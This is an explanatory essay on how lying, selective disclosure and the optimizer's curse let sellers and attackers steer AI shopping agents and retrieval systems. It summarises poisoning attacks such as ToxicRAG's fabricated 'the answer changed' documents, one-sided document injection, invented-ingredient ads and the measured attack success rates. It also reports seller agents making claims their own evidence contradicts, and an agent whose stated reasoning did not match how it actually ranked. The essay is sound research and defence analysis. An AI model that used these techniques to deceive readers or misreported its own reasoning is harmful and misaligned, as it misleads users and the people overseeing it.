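Kartik and colleagues built their model around two possibilities that cheap talk leaves out. The liar may face the work of fabrication, legal penalties or a guilty conscience, and some receivers may simply believe what they read.

Return to the storage provider, but let the user's need have no upper limit. A share α of agents are naive and buy whatever amount the provider states. The others are strategic and work out what the statement implies. The provider makes one statement to all of them and cares about their average purchase. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues derive, it states

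x + b ÷ α

With a bias of 0.12 and half the agents naive, the provider overstates the true need, x, by 0.24 terabytes. The strategic agents subtract 0.24 and buy x, while the naive ones buy x + 0.24. The average is x + 0.12, the amount the provider wanted.

The provider gets its ideal average however few agents are naive, because it exaggerates more when there are fewer of them. If only a tenth are naive, the overstatement rises to 1.2 terabytes and each naive agent's loss is 25 times as large. When all agents read the same public page, improving some of them can therefore make the lies more extreme for anyone whose older or weaker agent is still naive.

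A provider that faces a single agent of unknown type makes the same statement, but a strategic agent then buys less than the provider would like, and a naive one buys more. In this case the provider does gain when the agent is more likely to be naive.

When lying carries a penalty and every agent is strategic, the provider still exaggerates. If the penalty is k times the square of the lie's size, the overstatement approaches b ÷ k for large needs, so halving k doubles that limit. The agents correct for the exaggeration and buy x. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it, so a lie need not deceive anyone. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats most real communication as falling between two extremes, one where lying carries no penalty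 and one where it is impossible. Anonymous web pages are close to the first extreme, and language models have made them cheaper to write.

These results hold only if there is always a higher number to claim. Kartik and colleagues note that on a scale with a maximum, such as a five-star rating, the best cases bunch near the top and even strategic readers can't tell them apart. The device example is extreme because it has only two states, and no claim is better than "sound". A known seller makes that claim every time, and only naive agents buy. The seller's sales then equal the share of naive agents, so a crude lie beats the best test only if more than 60% of agents believe it.

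### What fabricated documents do to retrieval systems

Researchers have measured this credulity mostly in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a collection for the documents that best match a question, and a language model uses them to answer it. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can lie to the model.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, credit the first systematic demonstration to PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues. Part of each planted document was written to get it retrieved, and the rest asserted a false answer. Five documents per question were enough for a success rate above 90%. When Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack against GPT-3.5-turbo, it succeeded on 67% of questions from Natural Questions (Google searches), 87% from HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and 64% from MS MARCO (Bing searches).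 The system's accuracy fell from 74–82% to 13–33%, so the lies also harmed its users. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Later attacks build a more elaborate story around the false claim. Some RAG systems convert their documents into a network of linked facts, where a false claim with no supporting story tends to be isolated and not retrieved. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by forging a history that starts from the true fact and leads through invented events to the false one. The false fact has the latest date, so the model treats it as current.

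*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary RAG with just one document per question. A language model wrote each document, describing the accepted answer as formerly correct. It then invented a discovery or policy change that overturned that answer, and named several institutions that supposedly endorsed the new one. One example cites newly found studio contracts as proof that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. If a model that read only that document still didn't give the false answer, the writing model revised the document, at most twice. The attackers needed no access to the target system beyond the ability to add a document.

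Lu and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of the same three sets on four small models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. For each question, the model received the five best-matching documents. An attack counted as a success if the model gave the false answer and hadn't given it before the attack.

| Question set | Genuine documents in the collection | Questions for which a planted document was among the five | Attack succeeded |
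|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100% | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 66% | 61–63% |

The MS MARCO results suggest that when a planted document reached the models, they adopted its false answer more than nine times out of ten. A planted document reached the model for only 66% of questions, and the attack can't work on the rest.

A planted document's content mattered more than its search rank. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's method, reduced to one document, put a planted document first in the search results for 90% of questions, compared with 47% for ToxicRAG's. Yet PoisonedRAG fooled Llama 3 8B on 32% of the questions and ToxicRAG on 88%.

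The theory suggests why a story of change would work so well. Every honest page that contradicts a plain false claim is evidence against it. But older pages are almost no evidence against a claim that the answer has since changed, because they would give the old answer either way (their likelihood ratio is about 1). Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation or remove the parts of the story one at a time, but they found that naming more institutions or allowing more revisions made little difference.

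A good agent should usually prefer the newer page for test questions such as who currently represents a certain congressional district or when a show's new season comes out. It has less reason to do so for the cast of a 1995 film, which doesn't change. In the most extreme example, a model reported that a sprained wrist grants the ability to fly. If an agent gives that claim a prior of one in a billion, then just to reach even odds it would need a document about a billion times more likely to exist if the claim were true than if it were false, and text that anyone could make up is far weaker evidence than that. However, the models were instructed to answer from the documents supplied, or to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there, which gave them little room to reject a claim in those documents.

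The collections also contained an unusually large number of fake documents. Each held 100, which made up nearly half of the Natural Questions collection and a third of the HotpotQA collection, but only about 1% of the MS MARCO collection. Most of the fakes were about other questions, though. When Lu and colleagues added up to 100,000 genuine documents to the HotpotQA collection, ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than that of an older one-document attack.

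ToxicRAG's lead over rival attacks is less certain than its overall effect. It beat the best rival by at most 11 percentage points and tied once, and each figure comes from a single run. One run in a separate test of search methods used the same model, search method and number of documents as the main test, but its success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%, a gap larger than any of the leads. The model that wrote the planted documents also judged the results, but it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 285 of 300 cases, so biased scoring can't explain much of the effect.

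All four models are far weaker than those behind current commercial agents, and Lu and colleagues tested no defenses. Their results come from small models instructed to trust what they retrieve. Chen, Ren and colleagues found in their tests of search agents that newer models differ widely in how readily they accept false claims.

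## Can true facts alone steer an agent?

Lu and colleagues' method needed invented studio contracts to get a model to recast a 1995 film, and a good enough fact-checker could have caught the invented contracts. If a seller publishes only genuine results, a fact-checker will find nothing false. But the theory of disclosure starts with an argument that this seller should fail too, because a reader who knows the seller chose what to show can treat anything missing as bad news.

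### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose a laboratory scores the quality of every device, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own device's score and can either show the laboratory's certificate, which nobody can forge, or say nothing. The agent offers a price in pounds equal to its best estimate of the score.

If every seller said nothing, the agent would offer the average, £50, and any seller with a score above 50 would do better by showing its certificate. Once those sellers have done so, the remaining devices average 25, so the agent offers £25 for them, and every seller above 25 shows its certificate too. The offer then falls to £12.50, and so on. In the end, every seller reveals its score except those with a score of zero, who gain nothing by showing it. Economists call this *unraveling*. Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022)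 traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

Unraveling also works when the agent can only buy or decline. If everyone knows that the seller of a sound device can prove it, silence means the device is defective. Out of every 100 devices, the agent then buys the 30 sound ones and no defective ones, whereas the seller's best test would have sold 60.

The argument relies on strong assumptions. The certificate must be impossible to forge, and showing it must cost the seller nothing. The agent must know that the seller holds one and what the seller's interests are, and it must assume the worst when it sees no certificate.

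Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, point out that showing evidence is often not free. A firm may have to pay lawyers to sort through documents, or reveal a recipe to competitors. If the certificate costs £10 to show, sellers with scores below 20 keep quiet. Their devices have an average score of 10, so a seller with a score of exactly 20 ends up with £10 whether or not they show the certificate. Coarse evidence can also stop the unraveling. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that sellers who can certify only part of what they know may reveal only part of it. The theory then allows many outcomes, depending on how the buyer would interpret messages that nobody sends.

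Hiding evidence can be costly too. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Penalties like this push sellers toward disclosure, but someone who posts anonymously online has little reason to fear them.

### When the seller may have nothing to show

The condition most likely to fail on the web is that the agent knows what information the seller has. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. His key insight, according to *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

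Suppose the laboratory has scored only a share p of the devices, and sellers hide any score below some threshold t. A silent seller may be hiding a bad score or may have no score at all. The agent's estimate is a weighted average of the two cases:

estimate after silence = ((1 − p) × 50 + p × (t ÷ 100) × (t ÷ 2)) ÷ ((1 − p) + p × (t ÷ 100))

A seller whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between showing and hiding it, so this estimate must equal t. If half the devices have scores, t is 41, and sellers hide every score below that. The threshold falls to 24 when 90% of devices have scores and to 9 when 99% do, so even slight doubt about whether a seller has a score lets it hide the worst results.

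This doesn't harm a correct agent on average, because the £41 it offers is the average value of a device whose seller reports no score. The loss falls on honest sellers who have no score to report. Their devices are worth £50 on average, but they get £41 because sellers with bad scores also report none.

A web agent also has to notice what is missing, because nothing in its context marks it. In the theory, the buyer sees the seller decline to show a certificate, but a web agent might read twenty pages about a device without seeing any mention of a failed test, and it has to think to ask whether there were any. A missing fact is evidence only if the source would have included it had it been true. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests language models on this kind of reasoning, and one of its prompts requires the model to state the scope of the question and of the evidence before drawing a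 conclusion.

### Three good results out of ten

A seller with many genuine results can also choose among them. Suppose it tests its device ten times. Each test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the device is sound and 0.5 if it is defective. The seller shows three positive results whenever it has at least three, and never mentions the other seven tests.

An agent that treats the three results as the whole record multiplies three likelihood ratios of 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5), which gives 4.1. Its belief that the device is sound rises from 0.3 to 0.64, so it buys. But it should have asked how likely the seller was to find three positives to show. A sound device produces at least three positives in ten tests 99.99% of the time, and a defective one does so 95% of the time. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 1.06, which raises the agent's belief to only 0.31, so it should decline.

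The naive agent buys 96% of devices and is right 34% of the time, compared with 70% if it had never read the page. So true facts alone can harm an agent, in this case almost as much as forging every review.

How much three positives are worth depends on how many tests the seller ran:

| Tests run | Sound devices with at least 3 positives | Defective devices with at least 3 positives | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Correct choice |
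|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 4.10 | 0.64 | Buy |
| 4 | 82% | 31% | 2.62 | 0.53 | Buy |
| 5 | 94% | 50% | 1.88 | 0.45 | Decline |
| 10 | 99.99% | 95% | 1.06 | 0.31 | Decline |

The page looks the same in every row, so the agent can't choose correctly without some idea of the number of tests.

If the agent knows that the seller has ten results, it can protect itself by assuming that any it doesn't see are negative. It then buys only when it sees at least eight positives. The seller's best response is to show every positive it has, so the agent is right 87% of the time, the same as if it had seen all ten results.

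Gao found the same pattern in a model of sellers with large datasets. When the buyer knows how much data the seller started with, the seller reveals all of it. When the buyer doesn't know, sellers with bad products and plenty of data imitate sellers with good products and less data. A defective device tested 16 times will typically have 8 positive and 8 negative results. If the seller drops six of the negatives, the remaining results look exactly like a full record of ten tests of a sound device. A few bad results on a page are therefore weak evidence that the seller has shown everything. As in Dye's model, this hurts honest sellers. Even when a seller with a good product and little data shows all of it, the buyer has to doubt that the record is complete.

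### Do people notice what is missing?

The agent that takes three positives at face value commits selection neglect. In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin described a more general form of this mistake. In what they called a *cursed equilibrium*, each player underestimates how much other players' actions depend on what those players know. A number χ measures the mistake, from 0, where the player reasons correctly, to 1, where it sees no connection between the others' actions and their knowledge.

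Return to the laboratory scores, and suppose that every seller has a certificate and can show it for free. When a seller stays silent, a cursed agent gives weight χ to the average of all devices, 50, and the remaining weight to the true average of the silent ones. Sellers then hide every score below

100χ ÷ (1 + χ)

At χ = 1, they hide everything below 50, and the agent offers £50 for devices worth £25 on average. At χ = 0.5, they hide everything below 33, and the agent offers £33 for devices worth about £17. So unraveling can stop early even when everyone knows the evidence exists.

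*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling on people in a laboratory. In a simple game, senders held private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Their actions closely followed their stated beliefs, which suggests that they mostly erred in interpreting silence rather than in acting on their beliefs.

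The condition about feedback is a problem for agents. A shopping agent usually never learns whether the device it recommended worked, so it can't discover that it has been too trusting.

An agent can also collect a biased sample without any seller's involvement. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes this in systems that search repeatedly and then write a report. What the agent finds first affects its later queries and which results it opens, and when it stops searching, it misses whatever it would have found next. A seller who gets a favorable page in front of the agent early may therefore gain more influence than that page alone would give.

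### One-sided documents that are all true

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured how far true but one-sided documents shift the answers of a RAG system. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. They added two to seven short documents per topic, all arguing for the same side, to a collection of about 52,000 documents. A language model wrote the added documents from published arguments. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents written for the two sides and, after reviewing doubtful cases, judged that the sources supported all 252.

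For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 read the five best-matching documents and wrote a short answer. Another model scored the answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The average score, which is the share of supporting answers minus the share of opposing ones, was +0.04 before the researchers added anything.

Adding two documents per topic, about 6% of the collection's pro and con documents on that topic, moved the average to +0.115 when they argued for the proposition and to −0.129 when they argued against it. Adding seven per topic, about 19%, moved it to +0.373 for and −0.325 against. Models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot shifted in the same directions, mostly by similar amounts, except that Google's Gemma 4 31B moved only to −0.095 when the documents argued against the proposition.

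Search magnified the effect. The seven documents were 19% of the debate, but they made up 35% of what Claude read when they supported the proposition and 28% when they opposed it.

The prompt made steering easier by restricting the model to the supplied documents and barring it from calling them insufficient, even though saying so is often the best response to a one-sided file. The added documents may also have been more forceful than the genuine ones. One states that expert consensus "condemns the alternative". Because the questions have no accepted answers, the results show that the documents steered the models but can't show that the steering did harm.

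Yang and colleagues also tested a defense. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then passes on two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, searching as far down as rank 50 if it is short of any kind. It adds an instruction which warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The researchers tried each part separately at the two highest concentrations:

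| Side and share of added documents | No defense | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| For, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the defense's effect came from balancing. The instruction alone removed between a third and a half of the shift in one direction and about a tenth in the other, perhaps because a model can't weigh arguments that it hasn't seen. Balancing and the instruction together brought the average shift close to zero, and the defense also worked on the other four models. Classifying 20 documents took only about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. When nobody had added documents, answers with the defense covered more of the relevant arguments (4.5 against 4.0 on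 a five-point scale) with no clear loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tried choosing documents for variety of content, a common way to improve search results. Documents chosen this way can make different points and still all argue for the same side. When the added documents argued against the proposition, this method let in slightly fewer of them than balancing did (0.90 versus 0.99 per question), yet the average stayed at −0.148, compared with +0.038 under balancing.

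The defense depends on the classifier, and an attacker could exploit its mistakes. For a question about electronic voting machines, two of the added documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mislabeled them as opposing because of their negative tone. They filled both places reserved for the other side, so the model read four supporting documents and no opposing ones. The number of added documents it read rose from three to four. Nobody had designed those documents to fool the classifier, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker who knew about it could do so on purpose.

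### Can a short test find the agents that are easy to steer?

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) examines how selected evidence affects workplace decisions, such as how many days a company should require people in the office. A language model wrote 100 posts, ranging from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote. Agents read some of them and then chose an office-centered, hybrid or remote-centered option. The posts are opinions more than facts (one calls the collaboration in a shared office "truly irreplaceable"), so the results are about selection in general, not specifically about true claims.

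Usman first tested the mix of posts separately from their order. After reading 40 pro-office posts and 10 neutral ones, Llama 3.2 3B chose the hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs. After reading either a balanced set or 40 pro-remote posts and 10 neutral ones, it chose the remote policy every time. The answers to the two one-sided sets therefore differed by an average of 0.68 of a step on the three-option scale. When Usman used the same 50 posts and changed only which side came last, the difference was 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance.

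The null result for order comes from one small model. Usman tried a second, Gemma 4, but it chose the hybrid policy in all 300 runs regardless of what it read, so those runs can't show whether order matters. Cheng and colleagues found that order had some effect on the models in their courtroom experiment.

The main experiment tested a shortcut that Usman calls a counterfactual evidence audit. The agent reads five posts from one side in some runs and five matching posts from the other side in others, and the tester measures how far apart its decisions are. Usman then ran the same comparison with 45 different posts per run, 35 from one side and 10 neutral. The final test covered three families of models that Usman had set aside, each on six decisions. Across those 18 combinations, the short audit ranked the effects of the 45 posts well (a rank correlation of 0.855). It flagged 9 of the 13 combinations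 in which the 45 posts moved decisions by at least 0.2 of a step, and it raised no false alarms. A developer can therefore take a flag seriously, but because the audit missed four combinations, a clean result doesn't rule out a large effect.

Susceptibility varied greatly between models and between questions for the same model, so an average for each model would hide these differences. With the 45 posts, Granite 4 moved by a full step on office attendance and hardly at all on exceptions to the policy. Apertus moved by 0.85 on attendance, but on how to judge performance it moved 0.35 *away* from the side the posts favoured. LFM2.5 was resistant on most questions but moved by 0.60 on performance.

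Usman also gave seven models the same 45 posts as a file of retrieved documents instead of a social media feed. The models that had shifted most with the feed also tended to shift most with the file, though the five-post audit didn't significantly predict the file results. A warning that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one side had no reliable effect. It reduced the average shift by only 0.025 of a step, and most of that came from one model, OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues' instruction had a similarly weak effect when they used it without balancing.

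A separate test covered three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Five one-sided posts moved Sol's decisions by 0.20 to 0.70 of a step and Luna's by 0.65 to 0.75. With 45 posts, most of the 18 effects were close to zero, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sol and Luna had the largest shifts, each 0.40, when judging performance. Effects of that size could be real, because each version had only 20 pairs of runs, so the result suggests but does not prove that the agents resist steering when there are 45 posts.

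The larger amount of one-sided evidence may have had less effect because it made the selection more obvious. Five posts on the same side of a debate could be a coincidence, but 35 with none on the other side are almost certainly not a random sample, so a reader who allows for selection should discount the longer file more heavily. Usman's experiment can't show whether the Codex agents reasoned this way. If they did, an attacker would do better with a few well-placed facts than with many.

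### What should "balanced" mean?

Yang and colleagues apply their rule only to questions without a widely accepted answer, where giving each side equal space is reasonable. The rule works badly when the evidence favors one side. Suppose forty honest reviewers have tried a sound device, and 32 of them liked it. With the same likelihood ratios as before (4 for a favorable review, 1/4 for an unfavorable one), two favorable and two unfavorable reviews cancel out, so an agent that reads them still gives the device a 0.3 probability of being sound and declines. It would read the same mix about a defective device that 32 of the 40 reviewers disliked, so unless the reviews differ in quality, it learns nothing and is right 70% of the time. Four reviews drawn at random would make it right 93% of the time.

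Equal space also helps anyone defending a claim almost nobody else believes. If 48 pages report that a treatment is useless and two planted pages report that it works, the planted pages are guaranteed two of the five places.

An alternative is to match the mix of everything the search found. *Search Shapes Conclusions* takes as its standard the average direction of the evidence across all the candidate documents, and proposes a way to estimate it that corrects for how likely the agent was to open each one. This deals with bias from the agent's own searching, but an attacker can add documents to the pool, and a random sample of the pool will reflect the bias they add. When Yang and colleagues chose five documents at random from the top 20, the average was +0.330 or −0.234, only a little better than the +0.373 or −0.325 with no defense.

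Even a balanced mix of facts isn't neutral. After reading a balanced file, Usman's seven models gave answers that differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 of a step from those they gave with no evidence. Some of that change may be legitimate learning, so an agent's answer without evidence can't serve as the standard either.

For a question with a right answer, such as whether a device is sound, the agent needs a sample that no interested party chose. That might be a random draw from all forty reviews, or a trial registry that lists the studies researchers never published. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart on which one furnace has a low lifetime cost. The figures may all be correct, but a careful buyer would ask which other furnaces the salesman could have included, and an agent can search for those by name.

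Sometimes only the seller knows which results are missing. Gao cites statistical methods that estimate and correct for selective reporting, but these need many results, and a product page may show only three. The agent then has to guess how many tests the seller ran. In the earlier example, three positive results justify a purchase only if the seller ran no more than four tests.

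## How does choosing the best option help an attacker?

A seller who shows three good results out of ten has made a selection before the agent reads anything. The agent makes a second selection when it compares several products and recommends the one that looks best. Even if every page is honest, the agent has probably overrated that product. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It disappoints decision makers even when there is no attacker, and an attacker can use it to get a product recommended with little effort.

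### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an agent scores several devices for quality out of 100. Each device's true score is 50, but the agent has incomplete information, so its scores contain random errors. These errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 40 and 60.

Each device's score is right on average, but the highest score tends to be too high because the agent picks the device with the most favorable error. The highest score averages 58.5 with three devices and 65.4 with ten. In general, when the options are equally good, the winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

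Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal quality. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best device, and its true quality is no higher than that device's. So the agent overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the truly best device, which it overrates by zero on average.

The agent overrates its pick less when the real differences between options are larger. If three devices have true scores of 40, 50 and 60, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its pick by 5.4 points on average. With gaps of 20 points instead of 10, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overrates its pick by 2.1 points. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper had produced averages of only 2.2 and 0.5 points.

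Picking the highest score can still be the right policy. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the "curse" lies in expecting too much from the choice, not in choosing badly. That holds when all the scores are equally reliable, but when they aren't, the least reliable one has an advantage. If the score for one of ten equally good devices has errors twice as large as the others', that device comes out on top 24% of the time instead of 10%, because only unusually high scores win and it gets more of them. It also gets more unusually low scores, but a very low score is no worse for it than any other losing score. A seller can therefore benefit just from being hard to assess. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior estimate, which moves the least reliable ones furthest toward the prior.

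### One seller who exaggerates

Now let one seller add a fixed amount to its own score, for example with a few planted reviews, while the others stay honest. All the devices still deserve 50. The seller wins if its inflated score beats the highest of the honest ones:

| Devices compared | No inflation | +5 points | +10 points | +20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 3 | 33% | 48% | 63% | 87% |
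| 10 | 10% | 20% | 34% | 67% |

Inflating a score by 10 points changes it by no more than the agent's ordinary error, so the score wouldn't look strange. It nearly doubles the seller's share among three devices and more than triples it among ten. A longer shortlist makes it harder for any one seller to win, but it also increases the relative gain from inflating a score instead of being honest.

Steering the agent doesn't harm the user in this table, because all the devices are equally good. Suppose the seller's device deserves a score of only 40 and its rivals deserve 50. Against two rivals, it wins 11% of the time if the seller is honest, 33% with 10 points of inflation and 63% with 20. Each time it wins, the user gets a device 10 points worse than the alternatives.

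Errors that affect every device equally don't change their order. For example, a rumor that all the devices break easily lowers every score equally, so the same device still ranks first. The attacker therefore has to change its own device's score relative to the others. Lowering every rival's score by 10 points works as well as raising its own device's score by 10.

### Small changes of belief, whole decisions

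The agent in the running example buys only at a probability of 0.5 or more, so shifting its belief from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the seller a full sale. If the agent spent its budget in proportion to its belief, the same shift would earn the seller only an extra 2% of the budget.

When the correct probability is close to the threshold, a small shift in the agent's belief is enough to flip its decision, and the flip does little damage. If the correct probability is 0.49, an agent pushed into buying is right 49% of the time instead of 51%. If the correct probability is 0.3, it is right 30% of the time instead of 70%. An attacker who can shift beliefs only slightly can flip only close decisions, where each user loses little, but the losses add up if a million agents read the same page.

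Buying whatever scores above a cut-off also favors options the agent has overrated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language models that improve themselves by trying out changes and keeping the one that measures best. One of its calculations applies to a shopping agent that uses a cut-off. If a device's true score is 10 points below the cut-off and the agent's scoring errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the device passes 16% of the time. When it passes, the agent has overrated it by about 15 points on average.

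Real agents respond to much weaker cues than evidence of quality. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows, with positions, prices and ratings shuffled at random. Claude Sonnet 4 was an estimated 3.4 times as likely to choose a product from the top row as the identical product from the bottom row. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference. Yet when eight listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one 29% of the time.

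Allouah and colleagues also asked a second model to rewrite one product's description so that it would sell better. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model. With eight products, the average share is 12.5%. Only a quarter of the experiments showed a significant increase.

These models are now more than a year old, but newer work suggests the same. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave models a task designed for people and varied how it presented the options, such as by making one the default or suggesting it. Cues that barely affected people affected the models much more, sometimes improving their choices and sometimes worsening them. In recent reasoning models, this sensitivity fell to human levels only occasionally.

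### When every seller exaggerates

If every seller in the earlier table added the same 10 points, the inflation would cancel out and the best device would win as often as before. But sellers can only inflate real descriptions so far. Once a listing claims everything a buyer could want, its seller can add nothing more, and the better products can no longer stand out.

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, observed this among agents that sell to other agents. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran every tool on every test question to learn which tools could answer which questions. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description after every round. The seller was instructed only to get its tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or rivals. The buyers, Claude Code and Codex, chose a tool from the descriptions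 alone.

Sellers running on all five models tested claimed more and more over time. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers kept finding tools that worked. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote Amazon tool descriptions that averaged 4.7 claims contradicted by the seller's own evidence, compared with at most 0.8 for the others. Its sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, so they chose by position in the list. Their success rate dropped from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

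In that market, tools that could answer almost nothing received between a quarter and two fifths of the choices. An attacker would benefit from this result, although no seller there intended an attack.

### An ingredient that doesn't exist

Lowering the scores of rival products is harder than praising one's own, since shopping sites may forbid false claims about competitors. The invented-ingredient attack in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, by Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, avoids this restriction. The attacker adds one true sentence to its own listing, saying that the product does not contain the made-up ingredient. An agent that looks up the ingredient and reads the planted warnings then has a reason to mark down every competing product, because none of their listings says the same.

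The planted pages also give the agent a reason to treat silence as suspicious. They say that good manufacturers now label their products as free of the substance, and that a product without the label may still contain it. This imitates unraveling, but the agent learns nothing from the competitors' silence, because competitors can't deny using a substance they have never heard of.

Davidson and colleagues tested this on real listings from four datasets: beauty products, food supplements, jobs for Android developers, and holiday flats in Amsterdam. For the jobs and flats, they invented contract clauses with dull names that didn't reveal whether a clause was good or bad. An agent acting for a buyer, job seeker or renter scored seven listings from 0 to 10 and ranked them. The researchers compared its ranking with and without the added sentence, using up to 250 combinations of listings, invented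 terms and planted texts for each model and dataset.

They simulated the search, so the planted text always came back as the result. As an upper limit, they also tried putting the text straight into the agent's prompt, ahead of the listings. The table shows how often the attacker's listing reached the top two when it sat in the middle of the list, averaged over the models:

| Dataset | Sentence alone | With planted search result | With planted text in the prompt |
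|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Jobs | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday flats | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

For most models and datasets, the sentence alone had no measurable effect. When the simulated search returned no results, the models that had been easiest to steer went back to their normal rankings, so the planted text had caused the change. For the flats, the difference between the first two columns is within the margin of error.

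The effect varied by model, which the averages don't show. The planted search result steered the large models from Anthropic and Google, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It failed on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and often backfired by pushing products out of the top two. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also tended to move the attacker's beauty products and supplements down. The other three of the eight closed models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Grok models from xAI. Four open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, were tested only on the versions without a search, and text in the prompt steered all four.

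Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. Opus and Gemini Pro stayed steerable, and the effect on Gemini Pro grew for supplements. Changing the number of listings to 3 or 20 didn't remove the effect either.

A language model sorted the agents' written explanations by how they had treated the claim. Opus, Haiku and Gemini Pro took it at face value in 70% to 100% of cases, except for flats, where Haiku did so in 50%. The two GPT models left it out of 50% to 66% of explanations for products and nearly all of those for jobs and flats. When they mentioned it, they tended to treat it as clumsy advertising copy. This protected their users here without showing that they could spot a lie. An agent that skips unfamiliar "free from" statements might also skip one that matters to a user with an allergy.

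Some of the apparent resistance was misunderstanding. For the flats, five of the eight models misread the sentence in 18% to 36% of cases. They treated the invented clause as a protection that tenants would want, so a flat without it looked worse. Gemini Flash Lite made a different error with a vitamin patch. It treated the invented ingredient as a real cause of liver injury, then ranked the patch last because its text mentioned something so alarming.

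In one of the successful attacks, Gemini Pro moved the most expensive flat from sixth place to first, calling it the safest option legally. It gave that flat 9.5 points and a cheaper four-bedroom flat 9.0, even though it described the cheaper one as an exceptional deal. The user would have paid €300 instead of €270 to avoid a clause that doesn't exist.

### Doubting a page and following it anyway

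When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly whether the planted text was genuine, seven of the eight classified it as fake in at least 98% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 80%. But while ranking, the same models almost never described the claim as an attempt to manipulate them. Opus did so most often, but only 6% to 10% of the time when the text arrived as a search result.

Noticing the manipulation didn't always help. In one case involving beauty products, Opus flagged the search result as fabricated, called it a typical way to promote one listing over the others, and said it would ignore it. It then ranked the attacker's product second, though the same product had come fifth among the same listings without the added sentence. Rankings vary somewhat from run to run, so a single pair of runs can't prove that the added sentence caused the rise. But about 30% of the explanations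 that mentioned the invented concept indicated an effect on the ranking that differed from the actual change. A developer who checks for steering by reading an agent's explanations will therefore miss some of it.

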